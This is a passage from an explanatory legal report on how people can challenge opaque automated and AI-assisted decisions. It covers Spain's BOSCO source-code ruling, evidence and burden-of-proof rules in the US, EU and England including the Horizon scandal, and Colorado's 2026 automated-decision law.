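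The main improvement on the GDPR is that the right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a deployer cannot avoid it by showing that a caseworker was involved. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so someone in CK's position would still use the GDPR.

Article 86 is weaker in other ways. It binds the deployer, which may know little about how the vendor's model works, and it does not entitle anyone to the formula, the logs that other articles of the Act require, or other people's results. Simple formulas whose rules people wrote by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

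The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. The vendor of Whitlock's summaries would probably claim this exemption, and Whitlock would answer that condensing her medical history into a judgment of her needs is profiling. The SCHUFA judges refused to treat a score as mere preparation under the GDPR, but the AI Act contains an explicit exemption that vendors can cite.

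An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, has delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that they now start on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date covers the listed uses, which are the ones that matter here, and the second covers AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a challenger could argue that it has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems appear to be among those postponed. Until December 2027, someone refused a benefit by a caseworker who used AI should therefore rely on the GDPR and national law.

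## BOSCO: public access to the code of a Spanish benefits program

European data protection law lets a refused applicant demand reasons, but the company can keep its formula secret. People can obtain the formula through a freedom-of-information request if a public body owns the program. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the source code of BOSCO, a benefits program, to Civio, a Madrid foundation that investigates public bodies. Civio had sued as a member of the public, not as a refused applicant.

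### How BOSCO decides

The Spanish energy ministry launched BOSCO in November 2017 to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. It applies fixed rules and is not modern AI. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the discount is 35 per cent for "vulnerable" customers and 50 per cent for "severely vulnerable" ones, who must have lower incomes. The income limit depends on household size and can rise if, for example, a member has a disability. Some groups, such as large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

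A customer applies to her electricity company, and its staff type her details into BOSCO. The program checks them against government records and reports that she meets the requirements, that she does not, or that it could not do the check. It gives no reasons for a yes or a no, and the company has to follow the result.

People who already had the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. The free-software group FSFE reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that about 1.5 million customers then received it, down from 2.4 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. BOSCO can't account for all of that gap, because many people never applied. Civio had warned in 2018 that nearly two million households would miss out if the government did not simplify the process and explain it properly.

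### The errors Civio found without the code

Refused applicants had contacted Civio because they suspected BOSCO had handled their claims wrongly. On September 17, 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected by intellectual property.

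The ministry handed over two documents. One described what the program did and how, and the other listed the result BOSCO should give for each situation an applicant might be in. The eligibility rules are public, so anyone could compare them with these documents. As Civio recounts in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*, it used the documents to show that BOSCO was making mistakes, which it reported to the government.

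One mistake affected widows. FSFE describes a retired widow who earned more than the income limit but was still entitled to the discount because of her status. BOSCO rejected her automatically. The other mistake affected large families, because the program asked them for a consent that the rules did not require. Under the ministry's own order, a company can't process an application if a required consent is missing, so a family that didn't give the unnecessary consent could have missed out on the discount.

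Civio still wanted the code because design documents describe what a program is supposed to do. In Arkansas, for example, the home-care rules were public, but the mistake over diabetes and cerebral palsy was in the vendor's software. A programmer who misread BOSCO's specification could have made a similar mistake, and neither document would have revealed it.

### The state's arguments and the court's answers

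A court in Madrid rejected Civio's claim in December 2021, and the National Court rejected its appeal in April 2024. The two courts ordered Civio to pay a total of €3,500 in costs. The Transparency Council stopped opposing access during the litigation. The Supreme Court heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for Civio on September 11.

The government's first argument was intellectual property. Civio had answered that BOSCO merely translated the regulations into computer language, and Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations. The judges disagreed and treated BOSCO as an ordinary computer program protected by copyright, which Civio accepted at the hearing. But the judges held that a "mere risk of potential harm" to the owner did not justify secrecy, and the government had not explained what harm it would suffer. According to Civio, they also reasoned that the protection was weaker because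 the state owned BOSCO and did not sell it.

The security argument had persuaded both lower courts. An official responsible for the ministry's computers had testified that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach tax records or the names of victims of gender violence, or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's machines. Civio replied that the code should not contain the passwords to those databases. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that publishing code can create risks, but it criticised the lower courts for not weighing them in this case. Any program may have undiscovered flaws, so the official's reasoning would have blocked every request for code. The judges added that the state can foresee most risks and design against them, and that outside experts may find flaws the state has missed. They cited Radar Covid, a contact-tracing app whose code the government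 had published.

The argument about personal data was easier to answer because BOSCO's code contains the rules for handling an application, while the applicants' data are in separate databases. People can read the code without learning any applicant's income.

The government also argued that nobody needed the code to contest a refusal, because the eligibility rules are in the regulations and a refused customer only has to prove that she meets them. That is a fair answer to one customer who knows her rights, but BOSCO gives no reason for a refusal. The judges also pointed out that an error in a program has a "multiplier effect" because it recurs in every similar case. Most of the people affected will not complain if they assume the refusal was correct.

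Civio lost on a procedural point. It objected that the government had raised new reasons for secrecy in court, but the Tribunal Supremo allowed them because Spanish procedure lets both sides make arguments in court that they did not make earlier. A requester in Spain may therefore rebut the government's first reason for secrecy and then face new ones in court.

### How far the judgment reaches

Civio maintains that the ruling now applies to any algorithm that public bodies use and that affects citizens. The judges did state a general principle, that public bodies must explain in an understandable way how the algorithms behind their decisions work. But they wrote that this "may require" access to source code, and that the duty applies "to a greater or lesser extent".

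A public body that wants to withhold code must show that disclosure would harm an interest listed in Spain's transparency law. A judge interprets these exceptions narrowly and weighs the harm against the public interest in disclosure. If only part of the code would cause harm when disclosed, the body must normally release the rest. Civio had asked, as a fallback, for just the part of BOSCO that makes the decision.

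Several facts favoured disclosure in BOSCO's case. The program made decisions automatically, gave no reasons and controlled a benefit for people in need, and no independent authority supervised it. The judges also gave weight to Civio's role as a "social watchdog". Anyone may request access without giving a reason, but a company that wanted to copy the program might have a weaker case when the competing interests are weighed.

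The court did not decide whether the result would be the same if an official made the final decision with a program's help. It stressed that BOSCO was not a support tool, and the Spanish statute it cited defines an automated action as one in which no public employee directly intervenes. But the judges also wrote that explanations protect people against arbitrariness in "fully or partially automated decision-making". A Spanish claimant in Whitlock's position could quote that remark, but the agency would reply that her caseworker had set the ratings.

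The court also did not decide what happens when a private vendor owns the code. The transparency law covers information that a public body holds and has either produced or acquired in its work, so a program is not secret just because the public body bought it. But the vendor could invoke the separate exception for commercial harm, and the requester could no longer rely on the judges' point about state ownership. If the program runs on the vendor's servers, the public body may not have a copy to release, much as Workday did not have its customers' applicant records.

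### What the government has released

The government had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report, which lists enforcing the judgment among Civio's goals for 2026. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* publishes the documents from the case, including the two from 2019, but no code. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of the government handing over the code or of anyone inspecting it. The only confirmed evidence about BOSCO's mistakes therefore still comes from the design documents.

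Such delays are common in Spain. The same report counts 324 transparency rulings that the central government failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 that regional and local bodies failed to obey.

If Civio gets the code, a working copy would be more useful than a printout. An expert could write a second program from the published rules, run both on invented households and examine every case where they disagreed. The regulations list six special circumstances, which can occur in 64 combinations. Testing each combination for households of one to six people, with incomes just below and just above the limit, would take 768 cases, which a computer could run in seconds. The expert would have to replace the connections to the tax and social security databases with invented records, so the test would miss mistakes in the real databases, which can also make people lose the discount.

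The expert would also need to know which version of the code she had. Civio asked in 2018 for the code then in use. The rules have since changed so that recipients of the minimum living income, a benefit Spain introduced in 2020, qualify automatically. Code from 2025 might not show why BOSCO refused someone in 2018.

### A public request or an individual claim

A widow whose application was refused would have gained little by waiting for Civio's case, which took almost seven years to reach a judgment and did not change any customer's result. She could complain to the consumer authorities as soon as the company refused her, using proof of her pension and the text of the regulation. In November 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, partly on the same reasoning as in the SCHUFA case, since the program determines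 the outcome and doesn't just provide information. That gives her a claim to an explanation of her own result.

A public request is better for finding mistakes that affect many people. Civio published the documents it received, so any refused widow, lawyer or journalist can use them. An expert who reads code under a protective order, as in the TrueAllele cases, can't share it like this. Public requests and individual challenges also work well together, because refused customers gave Civio a reason to suspect the program, and the documents it obtained could help the next customer prove that her refusal wasn't an isolated mistake.

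Sometimes neither route is necessary. Spanish prisons use a scoring table, unchanged since 1993, to help decide on temporary leave. Civio analysed 250 court decisions about the table and built a simulator that shows how it works. Civio could do this because the table is a simple set of rules that judges discuss in their decisions.

FSFE stresses that the BOSCO judgment sets a standard only for Spain. A 2016 French law requires public bodies to release source code in certain circumstances, but French courts have still blocked access in some cases. A Dutch court refused a volunteer access to the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates. The public interest in that code was weaker than in Civio's case because the app is not used to decide what anyone is entitled to.

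### Requests for a learned model

Civio is now trying to extend the principle to AI. It has asked the regional government of Galicia for the model behind a system that matches unemployed people with job offers. The government and the region's transparency commission refused, and Civio appealed to the regional high court. In September 2026 it reported in *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* that they claim publication would make them lose their "return on investment" and cause unspecified security problems. The security claim looks weak after the BOSCO judgment, but the financial claim may be stronger if Galicia plans to license the system to others, because the Tribunal Supremo relied partly on BOSCO having no commercial use.

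Galicia might also argue that the judgment does not cover learned models. The judges described an algorithm as a chain of preset instructions, and source code as the algorithm's written form. This description fits BOSCO but not a neural network. Civio could answer that the transparency law covers any content a public body holds, whatever its format.

If the Galician system is a neural network, Civio would need its weights as well as the code that runs them. An expert with the weights could use Rickman's method on pairs of invented jobseekers who differed only in age or sex, without asking the agency to run the test or accepting a limit on queries. However, the Tribunal Supremo's answer about personal data might not apply to such a model, because BOSCO's rules are separate from its applicants' records, while a trained model can retain traces of the records used to train it.

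Many agencies will have no weights to release. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) reports that eight of the 17 systems in the Basque government's public register use Microsoft or OpenAI, and that none has a documented audit. The register includes a system that profiles jobseekers but omits the systems the Basque police use to score risks. An agency that uses a company's model over the internet can still release its prompts, settings, contract and test results. If its staff wrote the prompt, the prompt is the nearest equivalent to BOSCO's code, because it contains the instructions the agency chose and anyone can read them without an expert's help.

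## Who bears the burden of proof when the system cannot be examined

Civio has been asking for BOSCO's code since 2018, but a judge deciding one person's case can't wait that long. If the code, prompt or logs never arrive, the judge has to rule without them, and the burden of proof often decides the outcome. The side that bears it must persuade the court that its version is more likely than not to be true, so it loses if the evidence is missing.

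Suppose nobody can tell whether the agency cut Whitlock's home care because her summary left out her falls. She loses if she has to prove that it did, but the agency may lose on the same evidence if it has to prove that the cut was justified. In US civil lawsuits, the person who sues normally has the burden of proof. In Medicaid hearings, many states make the agency justify a reduction, while a new applicant must prove that she qualifies.

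Missing evidence helped the Houston teachers because their complaint was that nobody could check the scores. It doesn't help most claims in the same way. For example, a vendor's software isn't proven biased just because the vendor never hands over its bias tests.

This section compares the legal answers to this problem using the same facts each time. Whitlock and the agency both have her 140-page file, the one-page summary and the caseworker's ratings. The vendor produces nothing, so neither side has a prompt, log or test result.

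### Proposed Rule 707 in US federal courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert in a US federal court must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule doesn't clearly cover machine output presented without an expert. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program but doesn't know how it works.

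The committee published a draft of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. The party using the output would therefore have had to prove that it was reliable, and a vendor's refusal to cooperate would have counted against that party. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

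The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much, since it could include emails and faxes. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The worry is that parties may see a rule on presenting AI output without an expert as permission to do without one. NACDL (2026), which represents criminal defence lawyers, welcomed the committee's interest but asked it to pause because the technology was changing fast.

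The Justice Department told the committee that it would prefer no rule. It argued that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert when they needed one. Nicole Owens, speaking for federal public defenders, said they were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's analysis of who in those messages matters most. Each side has an interest in its position, because prosecutors would often carry the new burden and defendants would often benefit from it. But Andrea Roth, a law professor advising the committee, pointed out that a judge can currently admit that kind of AI analysis through an ordinary witness without testing its reliability. The safeguard the department described therefore depends on judges choosing to demand an expert, which no rule requires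 them to do.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It had rewritten the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though "in exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The higher committee met in June and approved other evidence rules for public comment, but Rule 707 is not on the list in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

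The revised draft's explanatory note would help challengers more than the rule's text. Under the note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the other side had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering the output has not shown the method to be reliable. That party could still succeed by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate in validation studies.

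Suppose Whitlock sued in federal court under this version, and the agency offered the summary to prove that she needed less help. Without the vendor's records, the agency could not answer any of the note's questions, and the judge would probably exclude the summary. Whitlock could still lose the case, because the caseworker could testify about her own ratings, and Whitlock would still have to prove any claim of discrimination. The rule would matter much more in a prosecution like Pickett's, where the software's output was the main evidence that he had held the gun.

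The change from "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" could also hurt some challengers, because a state with a points formula like Idaho's might argue that adding up points is not AI. And the rule would not normally apply in a Medicaid hearing, where the federal evidence rules don't bind the hearing officer.

### What came of the October meeting

The committee returned to both of its AI drafts on October 15, 2026, in Boston. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes as convincing fabrications made with AI. OpenAI's Shira Anderson doubted that anyone would find a scientific way to detect AI images, and a Meta manager agreed that people can't tell recent AI images from real ones. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) led with the companies' warning.

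No decision to advance Rule 707 seems to have followed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that work on AI rules has stalled amid objections from lawyers and judges. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who thinks the existing rules handle most AI evidence but agrees that they leave a gap for testimony by ordinary witnesses. For example, no rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would fill the gap with the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements made outside court. The committee considers that rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

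Draft Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes, splits the burden of proof between the parties. A party who alleges that AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it did. The party offering the item must then prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft is a long way from adoption, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

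This two-step approach is only as fair as its first step. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested facts that could meet it, such as missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who held the file. According to Brinsa, a person could see or hear at most two of Capra's eight facts in the item itself. If Whitlock suspected that the vendor had fabricated a log after the event, most of the evidence she needed to raise the question would be in the vendor's files.

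### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further for people injured by products. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product, including AI and programs that customers use over the internet.

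The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for their work. It doesn't cover a refused loan, job or benefit. According to its preamble, financial loss or discrimination alone does not make a manufacturer liable under the Directive.

If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the material. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so a vendor could not comply by handing over millions of unlabelled numbers. The Directive also eases the burden of proof in five situations.

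| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
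| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one is the most relevant to neural networks, and the preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It also mentions claimants who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Even when the technology is complex, the claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, which she might do with test runs on similar inputs.

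The Directive would not give Whitlock back the 17 hours. But if she lived in an EU country and broke her hip in a fall on an evening when she used to have a carer, she could claim compensation from the vendor as the software's manufacturer. She generally could not claim from the agency, which only used the software. The file and the summary together would probably make her claim plausible, so the court could order the vendor to disclose its prompt and logs. If the vendor refused, the court would have to presume that the software was defective.

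Whitlock would then probably win on the defect, but she would still have to connect it to her fall. The vendor could rebut a presumed link with evidence that the caseworker had read the whole file and would have cut the hours anyway. It might also object that the summary is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the CJEU held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Whitlock would answer that her complaint concerns the program that left out her falls, and that the Directive treats programs as products.

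The first presumption has a weakness because the court can order a defendant to disclose only what it has. A vendor that had deleted its logs before the claim might argue that it had withheld nothing. Whitlock would then have to rely on the complexity presumption and show that a defect was likely.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU dropped

The European Commission had planned a companion law to cover other kinds of harm. The AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022, would have covered fault-based compensation claims for any damage that national law recognised. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example.

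Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence if the claimant had first asked for it and been refused. If the defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The court would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if such a link was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss.

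Whitlock would have been in a much better position under this law. She could have sought evidence from both the agency and the vendor, and the vendor's refusal would have been enough for a court to presume that it had breached its duty. The Directive would not have restored her hours, but if national law allowed compensation for lost care, she could have claimed it without first breaking her hip.

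The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement. Technology companies had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules made the directive unnecessary. That argument is weak for refused loans and jobs, since the product liability rules don't cover them and the AI Act doesn't give people a right to compensation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

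A rejected job applicant in the EU can still use discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the CJEU held that if women earn less on average than men under an opaque pay system, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. The case predates modern AI, but a secret scoring model is at least as opaque as Danfoss's pay system. In the 2012 Meister case, a software company rejected a woman twice and would not tell her whom it had hired. The CJEU held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could treat the company's refusal to disclose any information as one fact suggesting discrimination.

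If the vendor produced nothing, an applicant with outcome figures like those in the Workday example would have a good chance of shifting the burden of proof to the employer, who could hardly meet it without the vendor's help. An applicant whose only evidence was her own rejection would probably lose.

### The English presumption that a computer was working

English law has helped the owner of the computer. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing that requirement because it thought that the requirement was hard to meet for large systems and that most computer errors were either easy to spot or due to wrong data. Parliament repealed it in 1999, with effect from April 2000. Courts then went back to an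 older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

The repeal came just as the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon, which did not use AI, recorded sales and cash and sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases involving Horizon, brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon records that might have shown what went wrong.

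In theory, a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution would then have to prove that Horizon had worked. But she saw only the shortfall on her screen, while Fujitsu kept the record of known errors. When hundreds of sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, it at first resisted disclosing that record, arguing in part that the record was not in its control. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, finding that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

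The presumption was only one cause of these convictions. The Post Office withheld evidence it had a duty to disclose, and in some trials it called a Fujitsu engineer to vouch for the system. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so the prosecution never had to prove its case. The old requirement might not have prevented the convictions either, because Fujitsu would probably have certified that its system worked. A stricter rule would have helped most if it had also forced the Post Office to hand over the error records at the start.

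The burden of proof also mattered in civil cases. In 2007 the High Court held that Lee Castleton, whose branch in Yorkshire had a shortfall of about £26,000, had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong. Castleton, who had no lawyer, couldn't do so, and the court ordered him to pay the shortfall and the Post Office's costs of £321,000.

In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, sent the Ministry of Justice a proposal to replace the presumption that computers work correctly. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults and the changes made to it, much like the bug reports and change logs in Pickett's case. If these raised real doubt, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. The ministry consulted on the presumption in criminal cases between January and April 2025, and suggested that reform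 should exclude routine material such as messages and photographs. The presumption stayed in force while ministers considered the replies.

If Whitlock lived in England and her council relied on the summary, the court would at first presume that the software had worked, so the vendor's silence would not hurt the council. Whitlock could rebut the presumption only because her file records the falls that the summary omits. If the system had produced only a number, she would have had nothing to contradict it and would probably lose that argument.

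The presumption that a computer was working properly also proves less about a language model's output than about an accounting system's. If Horizon showed a loss that had not happened, it was broken. A language model can run without any fault and still leave two falls out of a summary, because nobody programmed it to include them. Whitlock's lawyer should therefore argue that even if the model was working properly, that does not prove its summary is accurate.

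### Lost logs in US courts

The vendor may produce nothing because the logs no longer exist. In US federal lawsuits, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge can do about lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't restore or replace it.

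McMahon applied this rule to the deleted Signal messages in the humanities grants case. If there is proof that a party meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, let the jury presume it, or decide the whole case against that party. Otherwise, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. Before 2015, some courts allowed the presumption when a party had only been careless, but the present rule does not.

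In Whitlock's case the result would depend on dates and motives. Suppose the vendor deletes logs after 30 days.

| What happened to the log | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The vendor deleted it on day 30, and Whitlock first complained on day 60 | No penalty, because nobody had a reason to expect a lawsuit |
| Whitlock's lawyer wrote on day 10, and the agency forgot to tell the vendor | Measures to repair the harm, such as a new test run at the agency's expense |
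| The agency received the letter and told the vendor to delete the log so that she could not use it | A presumption against the agency, or judgment for Whitlock |

She would therefore still carry the burden in the first two situations. In the second, the judge might let her tell the jury about the missing log, or stop the agency from claiming that the log would have shown a careful review. These measures could be enough to win a close case, but they would not replace proof that the cut was wrong.

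Intent is hard to prove, but a habit of deleting records can be evidence of it. In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, Google had let staff decide whether to keep internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep evidence out of the case, and told the jury it could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. In the government's case about Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same practice in 2024 but imposed no penalty because one would not have changed his decision.

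The agency is also responsible only for records it should have kept, and it can argue that it had no control over the vendor's servers. A letter to the vendor alone may not create a duty to keep the logs either, since the vendor is not a party to the lawsuit. In the letter to the agency, the lawyer should therefore ask it to use whatever rights its contract gives it over the vendor's logs. If the vendor still has the log but ignores a subpoena, the judge can hold it in contempt. That may produce the log, but it penalizes only the vendor and doesn't prove anything against the agency. If the judge orders the agency to produce a log that it controls and it refuses, the judge can treat the disputed facts as established in Whitlock's favour.

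None of these penalties applies to a log that never existed, because no evidence was lost. Rule 37(e) doesn't require a vendor to start recording its system's runs, so Whitlock would need a separate law that obliged the vendor or the agency to keep records.

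## Rules that require records of automated decisions

Record-keeping laws mostly determine whether a log exists when Whitlock needs it. Colorado and the European Union have each passed such a law covering many kinds of decisions. Neither law had started to apply by early December 2026, and neither clearly requires a deployer to keep everything an expert would need to reconstruct a language model's answer.

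### Which tools Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers education, jobs, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services, including benefits. It regulates any technology that processes personal data and computes an output to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. Both a points formula and a neural network can qualify, but the Act exempts calculators and ordinary spreadsheets.

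Most of the duties apply only if the tool "materially influences" the decision. Its output must be more than a minor factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring people or narrowing the choices. A landlord's screening software materially influences the decision if the landlord rejects an applicant for scoring below 50 out of 100, but not if the landlord rejects her for lack of references before looking at the score.

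California's new privacy rules, which take effect on the same day, are narrower. They cover a tool only if the business uses it to make decisions without real human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*.

It is hard to prove that an automated output affected a decision when a human signed it. Loomis's judge, for example, maintained that COMPAS had made no difference. Colorado's Attorney General, who has to write rules under the Act, has proposed a presumption to deal with this. Crenshaw (2026) describes the interim draft of October 6 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses. The draft would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent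 with the outcome". The deployer could rebut the presumption by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

The Chamber objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but only the deployer has the evidence that could settle the question. The draft gives deployers a good reason to keep records showing that the reviewer read the whole file, because such records would be strong evidence against the presumption.

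### What a refused applicant receives

A deployer must give notice that it uses such a tool, but a prominent public notice or a nearby link is enough, and many people will miss it. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. The deployer must also explain her rights and how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used.

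The Act does not expressly require reasons, but the first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would. Under the draft, a reference to "internal standards" would be too vague, and the deployer would have to disclose any score that was a main reason for the refusal. A deployer that could not explain how the tool influenced the decision would be breaking the law. This would be hard to comply with when the tool is a language model, because nobody can reliably trace why it left out a particular fact. The agency could still describe what the summary contained and how the caseworker used it.

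The applicant can have factual errors corrected, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Under this rule, Whitlock could correct the entry about her sister, but not a rating of her needs. The August draft would then require the deployer to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result. That amounts to one of the "what-if" runs that Freiesleben and colleagues proposed, and she would not have to persuade a court to order it.

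She can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the tool's output. Under the August draft, the reviewer could not use AI, and the deployer would have to record who the reviewer was, when the review took place, what evidence was available and the reasons for the decision. The draft requires no equivalent record of what the first caseworker did.

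Deployers must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision. Under the Act, these "may include" version identifiers and change logs. An agency could delete the model's output and argue that copies of its notice and refusal letter are enough. Both drafts of the rules would let an applicant request the inputs and any final score or inference, but the request would be useless if the deployer no longer had them. The final rules could fix this by requiring deployers to keep whatever an applicant has a right to request.

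Breaking the three-year rule would not automatically help Whitlock in a federal lawsuit either. The official note to Rule 37(e) says that a separate legal duty to keep a record does not necessarily mean a party had to keep it for the litigation.

### Vendor documents and trade secrets

Vendors must give deployers a description of the tool's intended and inappropriate uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. They must also notify deployers of material updates and keep version identifiers and change logs for three years.

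The vendor's documentation could be more useful to challengers than the applicant's own letter. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs could not obtain records that belonged to someone else. Once a Colorado deployer has the vendor's documentation in its files, a court can order the deployer to produce it without deciding who controls the vendor's servers. However, the Act does not require vendors to supply test results, and their duties extend only to uses they marketed, configured or licensed the tool for. If a caseworker pasted files into a general chatbot on her own initiative, its maker would probably have no duties to the agency under the Act.

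Nobody has to disclose a trade secret. A deployer that withholds information for this reason must tell the applicant that it has done so. No authority then inspects the material and weighs her interests against the vendor's, although the CJEU requires this in Europe. If she doubts the claim, she can complain to the Attorney General or, if she has grounds to sue under another law, seek the material in discovery.

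### Enforcement and exemptions

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, so an applicant who never receives her letter cannot sue over it. The Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. At that staffing level, the department is unlikely to investigate many individual complaints.

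The Act leaves existing rights to sue intact, and complying with it is not a defence to a claim under another law. In a discrimination case under state law, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the vendor. An applicant could therefore use the records in such a case, even though she could not sue over a failure to keep them.

The Act's main duties do not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, or to their contractors, except in decisions about employment. HIPAA covers Medicaid programs and health insurers, so the Act would do almost nothing for Whitlock or the Lokken families even if they lived in Colorado.

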